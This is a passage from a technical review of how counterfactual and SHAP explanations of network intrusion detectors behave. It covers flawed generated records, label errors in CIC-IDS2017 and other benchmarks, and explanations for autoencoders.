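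All the explained records were attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods handle a false positive such as the monitoring tool's alert. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because most methods explained detectors that were trained separately, with accuracy on UNSW-NB15 ranging from 86% to 89%.

### A success rate of zero

Wachter and colleagues' method produced valid counterfactuals for almost no records in any of the three datasets. Galwaduge and Samarabandu conclude that simple algorithms like this one fail on network traffic. That would be surprising, because Marino and colleagues got corrections on NSL-KDD from a loss with the same two parts.

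The code came from *CARLA*, a library that Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) built for comparing counterfactual methods. In their results for income and credit data, Wachter's method succeeded on half of the records in one test and on all of them in three others. FACE, which returns real records from the dataset, succeeded on at least 94%. In the intrusion experiment, however, FACE and CCHVAE, a third method from the library, also scored zero on UNSW-NB15.

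In the library's own tests, the one run in which Wachter's method often failed took 15.7 seconds per record on average, while the successful runs took 0.03 seconds or less. On network traffic, the method failed every time but took at most 0.04 seconds. These short times suggest that it stopped because its own criterion for success had been met.

One possible reason is how the classes are coded. Pawelczyk and colleagues code the desirable outcome, such as an approved loan, as 1, but the printed sample from the intrusion experiment codes an attack as 1. Unless somebody reversed the codes, the library would have treated every attack as already having the desired outcome. This can't be the full explanation, because DiCE came from the same library and worked on two datasets, though its code may choose the target differently.

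A GitHub user asked about another possible fault. The weight on the distance starts at 0.01 by default, and the code appears to lower it in steps of 0.05. If so, the weight would become negative at the first step, and the search would then favor records farther from the original. This reading remains unconfirmed.

None of this proves that the settings were wrong, but they are a more likely cause of the failure than the method. Running the same code on a linear detector would test this, because a formula gives the shortest change there. If the code can't find that change, its failure on a neural network is not evidence against the method.

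### Checking generated records by arithmetic

Galwaduge and Samarabandu present one record from CIC-DDoS2019 and five counterfactuals for it. The table shows the original record and three of the counterfactuals, with an added row for the packet rate, calculated from the packet count and duration.

| | Original | Example 3 | Example 4 | Example 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
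| Duration (microseconds) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Packets per second, as printed | 666,668 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Packets per second, calculated | 666,667 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total bytes sent | 1,162 | 77,926 | 77,926 | 0 |
| Longest packet sent (bytes) | 581 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protocol number | 17 (UDP) | 17 (UDP) | 0 | 0 |
| Packets sent with a PSH flag | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Detector's class | Attack | Attack | Normal | Normal |

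The values in the original record are consistent with each other. Two packets in 3 microseconds is about 666,667 packets per second, and two packets of 581 bytes total 1,162 bytes. In all five counterfactuals, the packet rate doesn't match the packet count and duration. At 0.04 packets per second, a single packet corresponds to a duration of about 24 seconds, not one microsecond.

Examples 3 and 4 also list 77,926 bytes in one packet whose length is recorded as zero. Example 3 combines UDP with a PSH flag, which exists only in TCP, and Example 5 lists six flagged packets but only one packet in total. The detector still classifies two of the five examples as attacks, Example 3 and one not shown. The other three are valid counterfactuals, but a network could not produce any of the five.

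The outlier factor did not reveal the problem because it measures only distance. A record can lie close to many real ones and still break an exact relation between its features. On this dataset, the factor's logarithm averaged 0.15 or less for both versions of the diffusion method, which by itself suggests highly plausible records.

The obvious fix is to let the generator change only basic quantities, such as packets, bytes and duration, and calculate the rates from them. The detector must then score the record again, because it may classify the record as an attack once the rates are correct. Written network rules can also check whether a whole set of records could occur together.

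### Turning counterfactuals into filter rules

An analyst dealing with a flood of similar attack records needs a summary, not thousands of separate counterfactuals. Galwaduge and Samarabandu produce one with a decision tree:

1. Remove one type of attack from the training data and train the detector on the rest, so that this attack is new to it.
2. Generate counterfactuals for records of the missing attack.
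3. Train a decision tree to separate the attack records from their counterfactuals, treating the counterfactuals as normal traffic.
4. Follow the branches that lead to leaves classified as normal and pass through a node that is more than 90% normal. The conditions along each branch form a rule.

One rule from UNSW-NB15 describes traffic as normal if its connection state code is below 2, its protocol code is above 0 and at most 46, and its jitter (the variation in packet timing) is at most 91,403. The protocol limits depend on the order in which a program numbered the protocols, so renumbering them would give a different rule.

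The rules for an attack that used LDAP, a directory protocol, have a similar weakness. One of them requires an ACK flag and a protocol number from 4 to 11, which includes TCP (6) but excludes UDP (17). A filter that let through only traffic matching this rule would stop the UDP flood in the sample above, but also every ordinary name lookup over UDP.

The July 2025 preprint did not test the filtering. The journal version, *Novel Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Intrusion Detection Using Diffusion Models* (2025), added a simple test in which the counterfactual rules blocked every LDAP attack record, while a rule the tree had learned from real normal records let 4.9% through. Some of the counterfactual rules also removed a little normal traffic.

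This is weak evidence that the rules would stop a new attack. The detector was not trained on the LDAP attack, but the tree was trained on records of it, and the test seems to have used the same records. The tree may also have learned to detect faults in the generated records. For example, if every counterfactual has an impossible packet rate, that rate separates the two groups perfectly, but a filter based on it would be useless. A better test would derive the rules from the first hour of an attack and apply them to later attack traffic and to ordinary traffic from another network.

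Generating a counterfactual for one alert needs no true label, but a blocking rule makes sense only if somebody has confirmed that the alerts used to derive it were attacks. If those alerts included false positives from the monitoring tool's traffic, the tree could learn to block the tool.

### Building constraints into the search

Some methods restrict the changes from the start. *CANDICE* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) allows some features to change, such as the number of bytes, and fixes others, such as the protocol. It also keeps each feature within a permitted range. Its search minimises the sum of a penalty for missing the target class, half the distance from the original record, and half the sum of the absolute changes. The last term favours changing few features.

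The distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of Marino and colleagues' measure with Q calculated from how the features vary together in the data. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.03, raising only one gives 2.29, and moving them in opposite directions gives 4.47. Changing two features can therefore give a smaller distance than changing one, which conflicts with the aim of sparsity, to change as few features as possible.

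These constraints would have prevented some of the faults in the diffusion sample, such as the switch from UDP to protocol 0, but not all of them. Correlations capture only linear relationships, whereas a packet rate is a ratio of two quantities. And if the permitted range of a TCP flag comes from all traffic, a UDP record can still acquire the flag.

Li and colleagues rank features by generating five counterfactuals for each alert and counting how often each feature changes. A feature can therefore have only six possible scores, from zero to five, so a list of the top ten out of 41 features will probably include many ties.

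The ranking nevertheless did well in their tests. With a neural network as the detector, setting the two highest-ranked features to zero cut the average score of the original prediction to 56%, a larger drop than with any other method they compared. Two runs on the same alert shared an average of about 7.3 of their top ten features, compared with 5.7 for SHAP, and the method was about ten times faster than SHAP. DeepAID, a gradient-based method that needs access to the detector's internals, was faster still and gave the same ten features every time. These tests evaluate the list of features and don't check whether the altered records could occur.

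Evangelatos, Veroni and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations*, use penalties instead of fixed limits. They borrow the idea of energy from physics and look for a change Δx with a low value of

‖Δx‖ + λ Σ wᵢ |Δxᵢ| + μ |f(x + Δx) − t|,

where t is the output to reach. The sum covers features that experts consider critical to security, and the weights wᵢ make these more expensive to change. To avoid getting stuck, the search sometimes accepts a step in the wrong direction. Its probability of accepting a step that raises the quantity it minimises by 1 is exp(−β), which is 0.90 for β = 0.1 but only 0.00005 for β = 10. Raising β gradually moves the search from exploring widely to settling on an answer.

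Evangelatos and colleagues found that the method's changes varied more between runs than those of LIME or a plain gradient search, although they present stability as one of its strengths. They attribute the variation to there being several equally good answers. Even if so, an analyst who runs the method twice may get two different explanations. Their comparison also leaves out DiCE and other established counterfactual methods, and Galwaduge and Samarabandu object that it lacks the usual quality measures.

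The penalty on critical features is also questionable because it can hide the reason for an alert if a feature gets a high weight merely for being important. If many port scans caused the alert, for example, the analyst needs to see the number of scans, but a high weight makes the search avoid changing that number. High weights make sense for features that nobody can alter.

### Which label a generated record should have

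Counterfactuals can also serve as additional training data. In *From Hardening to Understanding*, Al-Essa, Qatawneh and colleagues (2026) took labelled records from NSL-KDD and a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and searched for the smallest change to each that made the detector assign it a different class. They discarded results that broke stated limits or moved too far from the original, gave the rest the labels of their original records, and trained a new detector on both the real and generated records.

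On NSL-KDD, the F1 score rose from 0.22 to 0.31 for attacks in which an outsider gains local access, and from 0.12 to 0.17 for attacks in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights. The new detector also relied more on features that fit these attacks, such as guest logins. Results on CIC-IDS2017 were mixed, and the original detector remained the best at finding one slow denial-of-service attack, with an F1 score of 0.47.

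All these figures come from a single split of the data with one random seed, so small differences could be due to chance. The generated records also increased the share of rare attacks in the training data. Al-Essa and colleagues didn't include a detector trained on extra copies of real rare attacks, which would have shown whether any gain came from the counterfactuals themselves or only from that larger share.

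If an altered attack keeps its original label, it counts as an attack even though the detector classifies it as normal. Galwaduge and Samarabandu's decision tree instead treats it as normal traffic. The two procedures could therefore give the same generated record different labels, and nobody has observed traffic that could show which label is correct.

This can go wrong with the small detector. Suppose we have a flood with c = 1, e = 1 and l = 0, correctly labelled "attack", and the monitoring tool's record, correctly labelled "normal". If we minimise the sum of absolute changes, as Al-Essa and colleagues do, the counterfactual searches from both records end at c = 0.5, e = 0 and l = 0. Retraining would then use this counterfactual twice, once as an attack and once as normal traffic.

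At that point the detector gives both classes a probability of 0.5. In training, each copy shifts the score in proportion to the difference between the probability and the copy's label, so the two copies have equal and opposite effects that cancel out. If the training data contained only the flood, adding the new record would train the detector to raise alerts on moderately busy hosts without any SYN errors, and monitoring tools would trigger more false positives.

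Keeping the original label is reasonable when the attack still works after the change. For example, traffic is still an attack if the attacker pads packets or slows down a password-guessing program. But a SYN flood record changed to have no SYN errors no longer has the feature that made it a flood, so there is no good reason to keep that label. Using the detector's predicted class as the label avoids this problem, but training on it only reinforces the detector's existing predictions, including its mistakes.

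A cautious team would mark generated records as synthetic, keep them out of the test data, and train on them only if an expert can say why the label still holds. If the label is in doubt, the team could run the altered attack on a test network to see whether it still does harm. This test would also rule out a record with one packet in a microsecond and a rate of 0.04 packets per second, because no traffic could reproduce it.

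## Checking the labels behind an explanation

People loosely use "label" for three things. A true class is what the traffic really was. A chosen class is the result a user asks a counterfactual search to reach, so it can be unhelpful but not false. Analyst-marked features are those that security analysts name as the right grounds for a decision. The table lists where explanations use each one.

| Step | What it needs |
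|---|---|
| Training a supervised detector | The true class of every training record |
| SHAP values for one record's score | No label for that record |
| A mixed background sample | No labels |
| A background sample of normal traffic | The true class of every background record |
| SHAP summaries grouped by the detector's verdict | No labels |
| SHAP summaries grouped by type of traffic, or by right and wrong verdicts | The true class of every record in the summary |
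| Dividing the loss among the features | The true class of the explained record |
| Selecting errors to correct | The true class of every record considered |
| The target of a correcting change | The true class of the misclassified record |
| The target of any other counterfactual | A chosen class |
| A reference answer for scoring explanations | Analyst-marked features |

SHAP needs no label for the record it explains, but the detector may have learned from millions of labels. If many of those labels were wrong, SHAP will accurately describe what the detector learned from them. Finding a change to a record that would correct the detector's error depends on labels more directly, because Marino and colleagues start only from records known to be misclassified, and identifying those requires their true labels.

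### What a wrong label does to the numbers

The SYN errors in the monitoring tool's alert had a SHAP share of +0.15 against a background of normal traffic. That share fell to zero when one in ten records labeled normal was really an attack, with an average e of 0.55. If those attacks have an average e of 0.9 instead, the background average rises from 0.05 to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135, and the SHAP share becomes 3 × (0.1 − 0.135) = −0.105. An analyst would conclude that the SYN errors counted against an attack. At e = 0.9, the sign reverses once mislabeled attacks make up about 6% of the background.

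The mistake isn't visible in the output, because the base score also changes and the total is still 1.1. Shares are least reliable for features whose value in the alert is close to the background average. The connection count's share of +1.4 is much more reliable, because even if the mislabelled attacks all had c = 1, they would have to make up almost 90% of the background to make it negative.

A wrong label is more harmful when the explanation is a correcting change. For the monitoring tool, the search lowers c from 0.9 to 0.5 and e from 0.1 to 0. If the record really came from an attacker's scan, the detector was right to raise the alert, and the correcting change explains a mistake the detector didn't make. The attacker could also use the same numbers to avoid detection.

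Averaging over many errors doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that one in five supposed false positives is really a flood with c = 1, e = 1 and no login, and that the rest resemble the monitoring tool. Correcting a flood lowers c by 0.62 and e by 0.92. The average reduction in c rises only from 0.40 to 0.44, but the average reduction in e rises from 0.10 to 0.26. An engineer who responded by making the detector less sensitive to SYN errors would cause it to miss floods.

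One in five is plausible, because wrong labels are concentrated among the apparent errors. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and that the detector finds the true class of 99.5% of records whether or not their labels are correct. The 100 wrong labels then produce about 100 apparent errors, while the 9,900 correct labels produce about 50 real ones. About two thirds of the apparent errors are therefore labelling mistakes.

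This arithmetic assumes that the wrong labels are scattered at random, but most of the known label errors in CIC-IDS2017 follow a rule. A detector can learn such a rule and reproduce the wrong labels, which then don't show up as prediction errors.

### Attack labels on flows without an attack

The CIC-IDS2017 dataset labels flows by address and time, regardless of their contents. Engelen and colleagues found that many of the flows labelled as attacks contain no attack.

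One cause is that CICFlowMeter ends a flow at the first FIN packet, although a TCP connection closes only when both sides have sent one. The leftover packets, mostly one ACK and one FIN, become a separate flow with the same label as the original connection. Engelen and colleagues call these fragments TCP appendices and found that they make up 25.9% of the dataset. The appendices differ between attack classes because the attack tools close connections differently, so a random forest could tell the classes apart by details unrelated to the attacks, such as header length.

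In other flows, the attack never started. Machines infected with the botnet software tried to reach their controller, which refused two-thirds of the connections. Most of the flows labelled as password guessing on websites, or as cross-site scripting (XSS, which plants hostile code in a web page), carried no data from the attacker. Two slow denial-of-service attacks brought down the server, which then couldn't answer the attacker's further connection requests.

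Engelen and colleagues first rejoined the appendices to their connections, then relabelled the empty flows as "attempted" and treated them as normal traffic in their experiments. The table gives the number of flows and a random forest's F1 score for several classes.

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, flows repaired | F1, also relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
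| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Web XSS | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Nearly all the improvement came from relabelling. Overall accuracy was 0.99 at every stage, so that number alone would not have revealed the problem. The XSS result is uncertain because a quarter of 27 flows leaves only about seven for testing.

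Mistakes in an audit are also easy to overlook. The paper's table lists 447,362 attempted flows, but that is exactly how much the number of normal flows fell when the appendices were repaired. The correct figure is probably 9,103, the total reduction in the attack classes during relabelling.

Part of the gain may come from how the new label is defined. The label depends on whether the attacking side sent any data, and the flow record includes the amount of data sent, so a detector can learn that rule without recognising a botnet.

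"Normal" may also be the wrong label for an attempted attack. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector that sees one flow at a time can't tell whether a failed connection belongs to a larger attack. The label is fair to such a detector, but a security team wants to know about an infected machine that keeps trying to contact its controller. SHAP values for one of these flows would explain why it looks harmless, and the team might then leave the infected machine alone.

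A label can correctly name the intended attack even if the attack didn't work. The denial-of-service tool Hulk should make a web server hold connections open, but the outdated version used for CIC-IDS2017 signals the server to close them, which makes the attack ineffective. Hulk accounts for more than a third of the attack flows in the corrected dataset. An explanation of what this detector classifies as denial of service therefore largely describes traffic from an ineffective attack.

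### Attacks with a normal label

Labelling attacks as normal is worse for SHAP than the opposite error, because it puts attacks in the normal traffic used as the background. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (Lanvin and colleagues, 2022) reports duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and mislabelled attacks. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) lists 64,185 flows labelled as port scans on the Thursday in the version corrected by Lanvin and colleagues, and none in the original dataset or the 2021 correction.

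Those scans make up about 18% of Thursday's supposedly normal traffic, nearly twice the contamination in the worked example. Monday's traffic is a better source for a normal background because it contains no attacks.

The missing scan labels may also have affected recent results. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, trained detectors on traffic from Monday to Thursday and tested them on a replay of Friday's. When port scans dominated the traffic, detectors with the conventional features caught only 10% to 25% of the attacks. The Friday data had about 703,000 flows, as in the original dataset, so the labels were probably the original ones too. In that case, the detectors were trained on data that included port scans labelled as normal, and every port scan they missed on Friday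 counted as an error.

This can't be the only reason for the poor results, because the same detectors caught at most 0.5% of attacks during Friday's denial-of-service surge. But SHAP values for a missed scan might well show typical signs of scanning as evidence of normal traffic. An engineer might then blame the features or the model when Thursday's labels were wrong.

### How much the corrections changed detection

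Pekar and Jozsa trained random forests on the original dataset, the two corrected versions and two versions they made themselves with a different extraction tool. They found high scores on all five and couldn't confirm the large improvements the earlier audits had reported. On Thursday's data, the F1 score for telling attacks from normal traffic was 0.940 on the original, 0.937 on the 2021 correction and 0.983 on the version with the scans relabelled.

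The biggest difference was on Tuesday, when the forest detected 77% of the attacks in the original version and over 99.8% in every other version. But in a second experiment, with only 15 selected features, it detected 99.7% of the attacks in the original version. The poor first result may have been due more to the choice of features than to the labels.

These findings conflict less with those of Engelen and colleagues than they seem to. Pekar and Jozsa report scores that combine all attacks or average over the classes, and a few hundred botnet flows have little effect on such scores. Both studies found that overall scores were high before and after. Pekar and Jozsa sensibly conclude that a random forest will fit whatever regularities the records have, so a high score is no evidence that the labels are right.

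They also found a new fault in the corrected versions. The repaired CICFlowMeter keeps updating a flow after the connection has ended, and some flows end up with more than 100 FIN or RST flags (an RST packet refuses or aborts a connection). In the 2021 correction, 94% of Wednesday's flows with more than two RST flags are attacks. Commercial flow meters typically stop at the first such flag, so a detector that relies on high counts would not find them on most company networks. If the RST count ranks high in a SHAP chart for this version, the extraction tool may be the cause.

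Researchers now often clean the data further. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, from November 2026, uses a corrected release and removes exact duplicates and flows whose labels conflict. The remaining data includes 736 botnet flows, 104 web attacks and only 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 port-scan flows in the 2021 correction.

Two identical records can have conflicting labels that are both correct, for example when one comes from a monitoring tool and the other from an attacker's scan. Removing conflicts deletes both records, so the remaining data lack the cases that an analyst would find hardest. It would be better to count the conflicts and look at some of them before deleting any.

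### Labels in other datasets

CIC-IDS2017 has had the most scrutiny, but its labels are not necessarily the worst. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found many further errors in it and in its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They had to reverse-engineer the labelling rules, and they recommend that anyone who releases a dataset include its rules. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) also says it isn't clear how the makers of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 assigned the labels.

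In the broadest audit, *Pillars of Sand*, Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022) manually examined 67 attack classes in five datasets, including UNSW-NB15. In 6 classes, more than half of the flows were mislabeled, and in another 14, some were. For 10 classes, they couldn't identify the attack in most of the flows or say why the traffic should count as malicious. Only 10 of the 67 classes had no problems. The researchers focused on the attack labels, so they may have missed attacks hidden in normal traffic.

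In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, which includes a 2024 study of flawed benchmark design, Flood (2025) reports that artefacts in a dataset can degrade accuracy by more than 90%. Many of those flaws, such as highly repetitive traffic, would remain even if every label were right. The labelling problem also extends beyond this family of staged flow datasets, as Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) describe the official labels of DARPA OpTC, a large dataset of network and host data, as imprecise.

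After these repairs, the name "CIC-IDS2017" can refer to any of several datasets. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) lists an improved version and a separate one called LYCOS-IDS2017. Lanvin and colleagues, and Pekar and Jozsa, have also made their own versions. Two papers that explain detectors trained on CIC-IDS2017 may therefore disagree only because they used different labels.

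### When new labels change the explanation

In their audit, Engelen and colleagues directly observed that relabelling changed an explanation. On the original data, the random forest used the presence of RST packets as a sign of botnet traffic, because most flows with that label were refused connections. After relabelling, the absence of RST packets became an important sign of botnet traffic instead.

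The slow denial-of-service attack Slowhttptest is perhaps more instructive, because its F1 score hardly changed, from 0.98 before the corrections to 0.99 after them, even though the class lost almost 70% of its flows. But the forest began to use the time between packets, which makes sense for an attack that sends fragments of a request at intervals. The reasons for a model's decisions can therefore improve while its score stays the same, and only an explanation would show this.

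Pekar and Jozsa also compared feature importance across their five versions and found that the FIN and RST flags rarely ranked near the top except on Friday. The botnet traffic is from Friday, but it makes up only about 0.3% of that day's attack flows in the corrected versions, so it can hardly explain the ranking. A chart for a whole day could easily fail to show the reversal that Engelen and colleagues saw in one small class.

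Both studies report importance for whole models, so neither shows how much a single alert's SHAP values would change. Leemann and colleagues' experiment with randomly reversed labels doesn't show this either, because they counted misclassified counterfactuals. Random reversals are also a poor imitation of the errors in these benchmarks, where one rule mislabelled tens of thousands of scans at once.

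The material for a better test is available. *CNS2022 Code*, the software that goes with the audit by Liu and colleagues, includes scripts for isolating the effect of the labelling errors on classifiers. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Label the same flows twice, once with the old rules and once with the corrected ones.
2. Train a detector on each set of labels, with the same settings and random seed.
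3. Explain the same alerts from both detectors against the same background records, and compare the shares.
4. Repeat the training with other seeds to see how much the shares vary when the labels stay the same.

If relabelling changes the shares no more than a new seed does, the labelling errors don't matter much for that class. The background should stay fixed, because otherwise the relabelled records would also change what the alert is compared with.

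### A label column among the features

Sometimes a detector's inputs include the label. Suppose an engineer forgets to remove a column y that is 1 for attacks and 0 for normal traffic, and training produces the model z = 10y − 5. Against a background that is half attacks, y has a SHAP value of +5 for every attack and −5 for every normal record, while every other feature has a SHAP value of 0.

In a summary plot, y would be the top row, with a tight cluster of dots on each side of zero, each in a different colour. Every other row would shrink to a narrow line at zero. A genuine feature rarely shows such a clean split, because some attacks have ordinary values. The y column doesn't exist on a live network, and if the software fills it with zeros, the detector never raises an alert.

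Bouke and colleagues came across this risk in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. In the file they used, the label column contains only 0s and 1s, so it looks like any other numerical column. They removed it before training and computing SHAP values, then used a program to check that no feature name contained "label", "class", "attack", "binary" or "multi". All four of their datasets passed. Without the label column, all seven types of model they tried detected less than 44% of the attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so a near-perfect score on that file is a reason to look for a leak.

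The check takes a minute to run and is worth adopting, but it finds only columns whose names make clear that they reveal the label. It would miss a label stored as "target" or "y", or a row number, which reveals the label when the file lists all the attacks together.

Checking the values in each column catches more than checking the column names. For each column alone, one can calculate the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack has a higher value than a randomly chosen normal record, with ties counting half. A useless column has an AUC of about 0.5, and a leaked label has an AUC of exactly 1, or 0 if the codes are reversed. In UNSW-NB15, Bouke and colleagues found an AUC of 0.989 for the source's time-to-live value, which they attribute to the test network. This column is not a label and its name would not raise suspicion, but it separates attacks from normal records almost as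 well as a label would.

If a column stores attack names as numeric codes, its AUC can be misleading, because the code for normal traffic may fall between the codes for attacks. A small decision tree trained on that column alone will find the leak. Someone who knows the network still has to judge whether the columns that stand out are leaks, since a few attacks are obvious from one number.

### Who labels live traffic

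Without a timetable of attacks, labels have to come from another detector, as in the campus test of Trustee, or from people. A detector's labels are easy to get, but an "error" then means only that the two detectors disagree.

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, used labels from people. The data came from 60 days of alerts at the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology, where Suricata, a signature-based system, monitors the network. An algorithm grouped the alerts, and people marked each group as "important" or "irrelevant". The researchers trained and tested their model on 10,000 groups of each kind.

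Unlike the benchmark labels, those labels don't separate attacks from normal traffic. "Irrelevant" includes false positives, but also real threats of low priority, such as frequent scans for old vulnerabilities. If an engineer treated all irrelevant alerts as normal traffic, the normal background would include real scans, as it did in Thursday's data. Comparing an alert with the irrelevant ones is useful for showing why the model rates it as more urgent than usual, but it doesn't show why the traffic looks like an attack.

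The Tallinn data also contain a label that is a legitimate input. The SCAS column records whether the grouping algorithm classed an alert group as typical or as an outlier, and the analysts named it as one of five features that matter for judging an alert. Its value is available before anyone has to decide, so it isn't a leak in the usual sense. However, if the people who labelled the groups could see it, the model may have partly learned how they react to the algorithm. A report on such data should therefore state what the labellers could see.

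### The price of a label and the value of a second opinion

Benchmark makers use timetables because labelling every flow by hand would take too long. At one minute per flow, a person would need about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work, to label the 2.8 million flows of CIC-IDS2017. At the same speed, the 20,000 alert groups in the Tallinn experiment would take about eight weeks. One minute is an assumption, and an optimistic one if the labeller has to open the packet capture or ask a colleague what a machine was doing.

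Checking existing labels takes much less work. If someone checks n randomly chosen labels and finds none wrong, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 correct labels suggest a rate below 1%. However, each class should be sampled separately. A random sample of 300 flows from all of CIC-IDS2017 would most likely include none labelled XSS, and so would miss the errors in that class. Checking ten flows labelled XSS would almost certainly have exposed them, since about 96% of the flows with that label contained no attack.

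For labels that depend on judgment, it helps to have two people label the same sample independently. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure when most alerts are false. Suppose that two analysts judge 1,000 alerts, and that both call 900 false and 40 real but disagree on the other 60, with each analyst calling 30 of those real. They agree on 94%. But each of them calls 7% of the alerts real, and two people who did so at random would agree on 87% anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

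κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The analysts' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.940 − 0.870)/(1 − 0.870), or about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 100 alerts that at least one analyst considered real, they agreed on only 40. An explanation of the detector's "errors" on the other 60 would depend on which analyst's labels the engineer used.

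### A checklist

1. Name the exact version of the dataset and the tool that extracted the flows, and find out who or what assigned the labels.
2. Search the feature names for label words, then test how well each column separates the classes by itself.
3. Check at least ten records from every class, including normal traffic from every day, against the packet captures where they exist.
4. Count identical records with different labels, and find out why they conflict before removing them.
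5. Recompute the SHAP values with a second normal background, from another day if possible, and don't interpret shares that change sign.
6. Before explaining a false positive or a missed attack, confirm the true class with evidence from outside the flow record, such as the owner of the machine.
7. If people supplied the labels, report the question they answered, the information they could see and how often two of them agreed.

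## Explaining a detector with few labels or none

A security team without reliable attack labels can train a detector on ordinary traffic and have it flag whatever differs from that traffic. The usual choice is an autoencoder, which compresses each record and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic rebuilds normal records well and unusual ones badly. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt values, and the detector raises an alert when it exceeds a threshold.

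Each feature has its own part of the error, but these parts may not show which feature caused the alert. The network rebuilds every feature from all the others, so a large error in one feature may come from an unusual value in another.

### Explaining the largest errors one at a time

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, trace each large error back to the inputs that influenced it:

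1. Rank the features by their error, and keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 80%.
2. For each of these features, treat its rebuilt value as the model's output and use KernelSHAP to compute the shares of the other features. The background sample has 200 records.
3. If the feature's actual value is above its rebuilt value, inputs with negative shares raised the error and inputs with positive shares offset it. If the actual value is below the rebuilt value, reverse the signs.
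4. Show the analyst the strongest inputs on each side.

Step 3 is impossible without the signs of the SHAP values. Komarchesqui (2026), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence for Optimization of Anomaly Detection Systems in Computer Networks*, observes that most authors use SHAP only to show how important each feature is and ignore the direction of its effect.

Three formulas can stand in for a small autoencoder. With c, e and l as before, the rebuilt values are

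ĉ = 0.04 + 0.8e + 0.15l, ê = 0.03 + 0.1c, l̂ = 0.76 + 0.2c.

These formulas rebuild the average normal record (c = 0.2, e = 0.05, l = 0.8) exactly. The table shows the result for the monitoring tool, with normal traffic as the background.

| Feature | Actual | Rebuilt | Squared error | Raised the error | Offset the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | 0 | 0.94 | 0.884 | c (+0.14) | none |
| c | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.608 | l (−0.12) | e (+0.04) |
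| e | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.0004 | not explained | not explained |

The total error is 1.49, enough to raise an alert if the threshold is 1. The login flag accounts for 59% of it and the connection count for 41%, so the 80% rule keeps both. The shares show that the two errors are linked. In this autoencoder, busier machines are more likely to have logged in, so the high count and the missing login each make the other more surprising.

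However, the shares explain only a small part of each error. The rebuilt count is 0.78 below the actual count, but the average normal count of 0.2 is already 0.70 below it. The missing login and the SYN errors together account for the remaining 0.08. An analyst who sees only the shares might attribute the error to the missing login, when most of it comes from the count itself.

Antwarg and colleagues also tried explaining the total error as a single output. The features with the highest SHAP values were mostly those with the largest errors, so they preferred the method that shows how features are connected. An astronomy paper, *Feature-driven anomaly flagging in obscured active galactic nucleus light curves with autoencoders* (2026), explains the total error with less computation by training a tree-based model to predict the autoencoder's error and applying TreeSHAP to that model. These SHAP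 values describe the tree-based model, so they are useful only if it predicts the error well.

### How well the method worked

Antwarg and colleagues first tested their method on autoencoders for which they knew the correct explanations. They generated a million records in which the fifth feature was the sum of the first two and the sixth was the sum of the next two. They then broke one of these sums in 5,000 records. The method identified the right features for all but seven of them, and for those seven as well when it used a larger background sample. It also identified the right features for every anomaly in a dataset with 22 yes-or-no features, where the autoencoder had learned the relations from data.

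The results on real data were weaker. The test replaced the values of the leading features in 400 anomalies from each of two datasets, then measured the error again. The error should fall if the explanation is right.

| Average error | Credit card fraud | KDD Cup 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.0252 | 0.0005 |
| SHAP's features set to their averages | 0.0173 | 0.0006 |
| Random features set to their averages | 0.0181 | 0.0017 |
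| SHAP's features set to their rebuilt values | 0.0173 | 0.0003 |
| Random features set to their rebuilt values | 0.0182 | 0.0004 |

On the intrusion data, replacing values with averages slightly increased the error, although the paper reports a reduction for both datasets. Averages can break the relations between features, as KernelSHAP's hybrid records do, so the test partly measures the damage from the replacement. The features SHAP selected still did better than random ones in every comparison, though only slightly better on the credit card data. The intrusion test covered only one type of attack, a denial-of-service attack called "back".

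Experts on car warranties used the explanations to review 114 unusual claims. The four experts the researchers interviewed said the explanations showed them where to start, but nobody reviewed the same claims without explanations for comparison.

### Where labels come back in

An autoencoder doesn't need attack labels for training, but somebody has to make sure that the training traffic is normal. If researchers trained it on Thursday's flows labelled normal in CIC-IDS2017 instead of Monday's, it would also learn to reconstruct the mislabelled port scans among them. Later scans might then raise no alert to explain.

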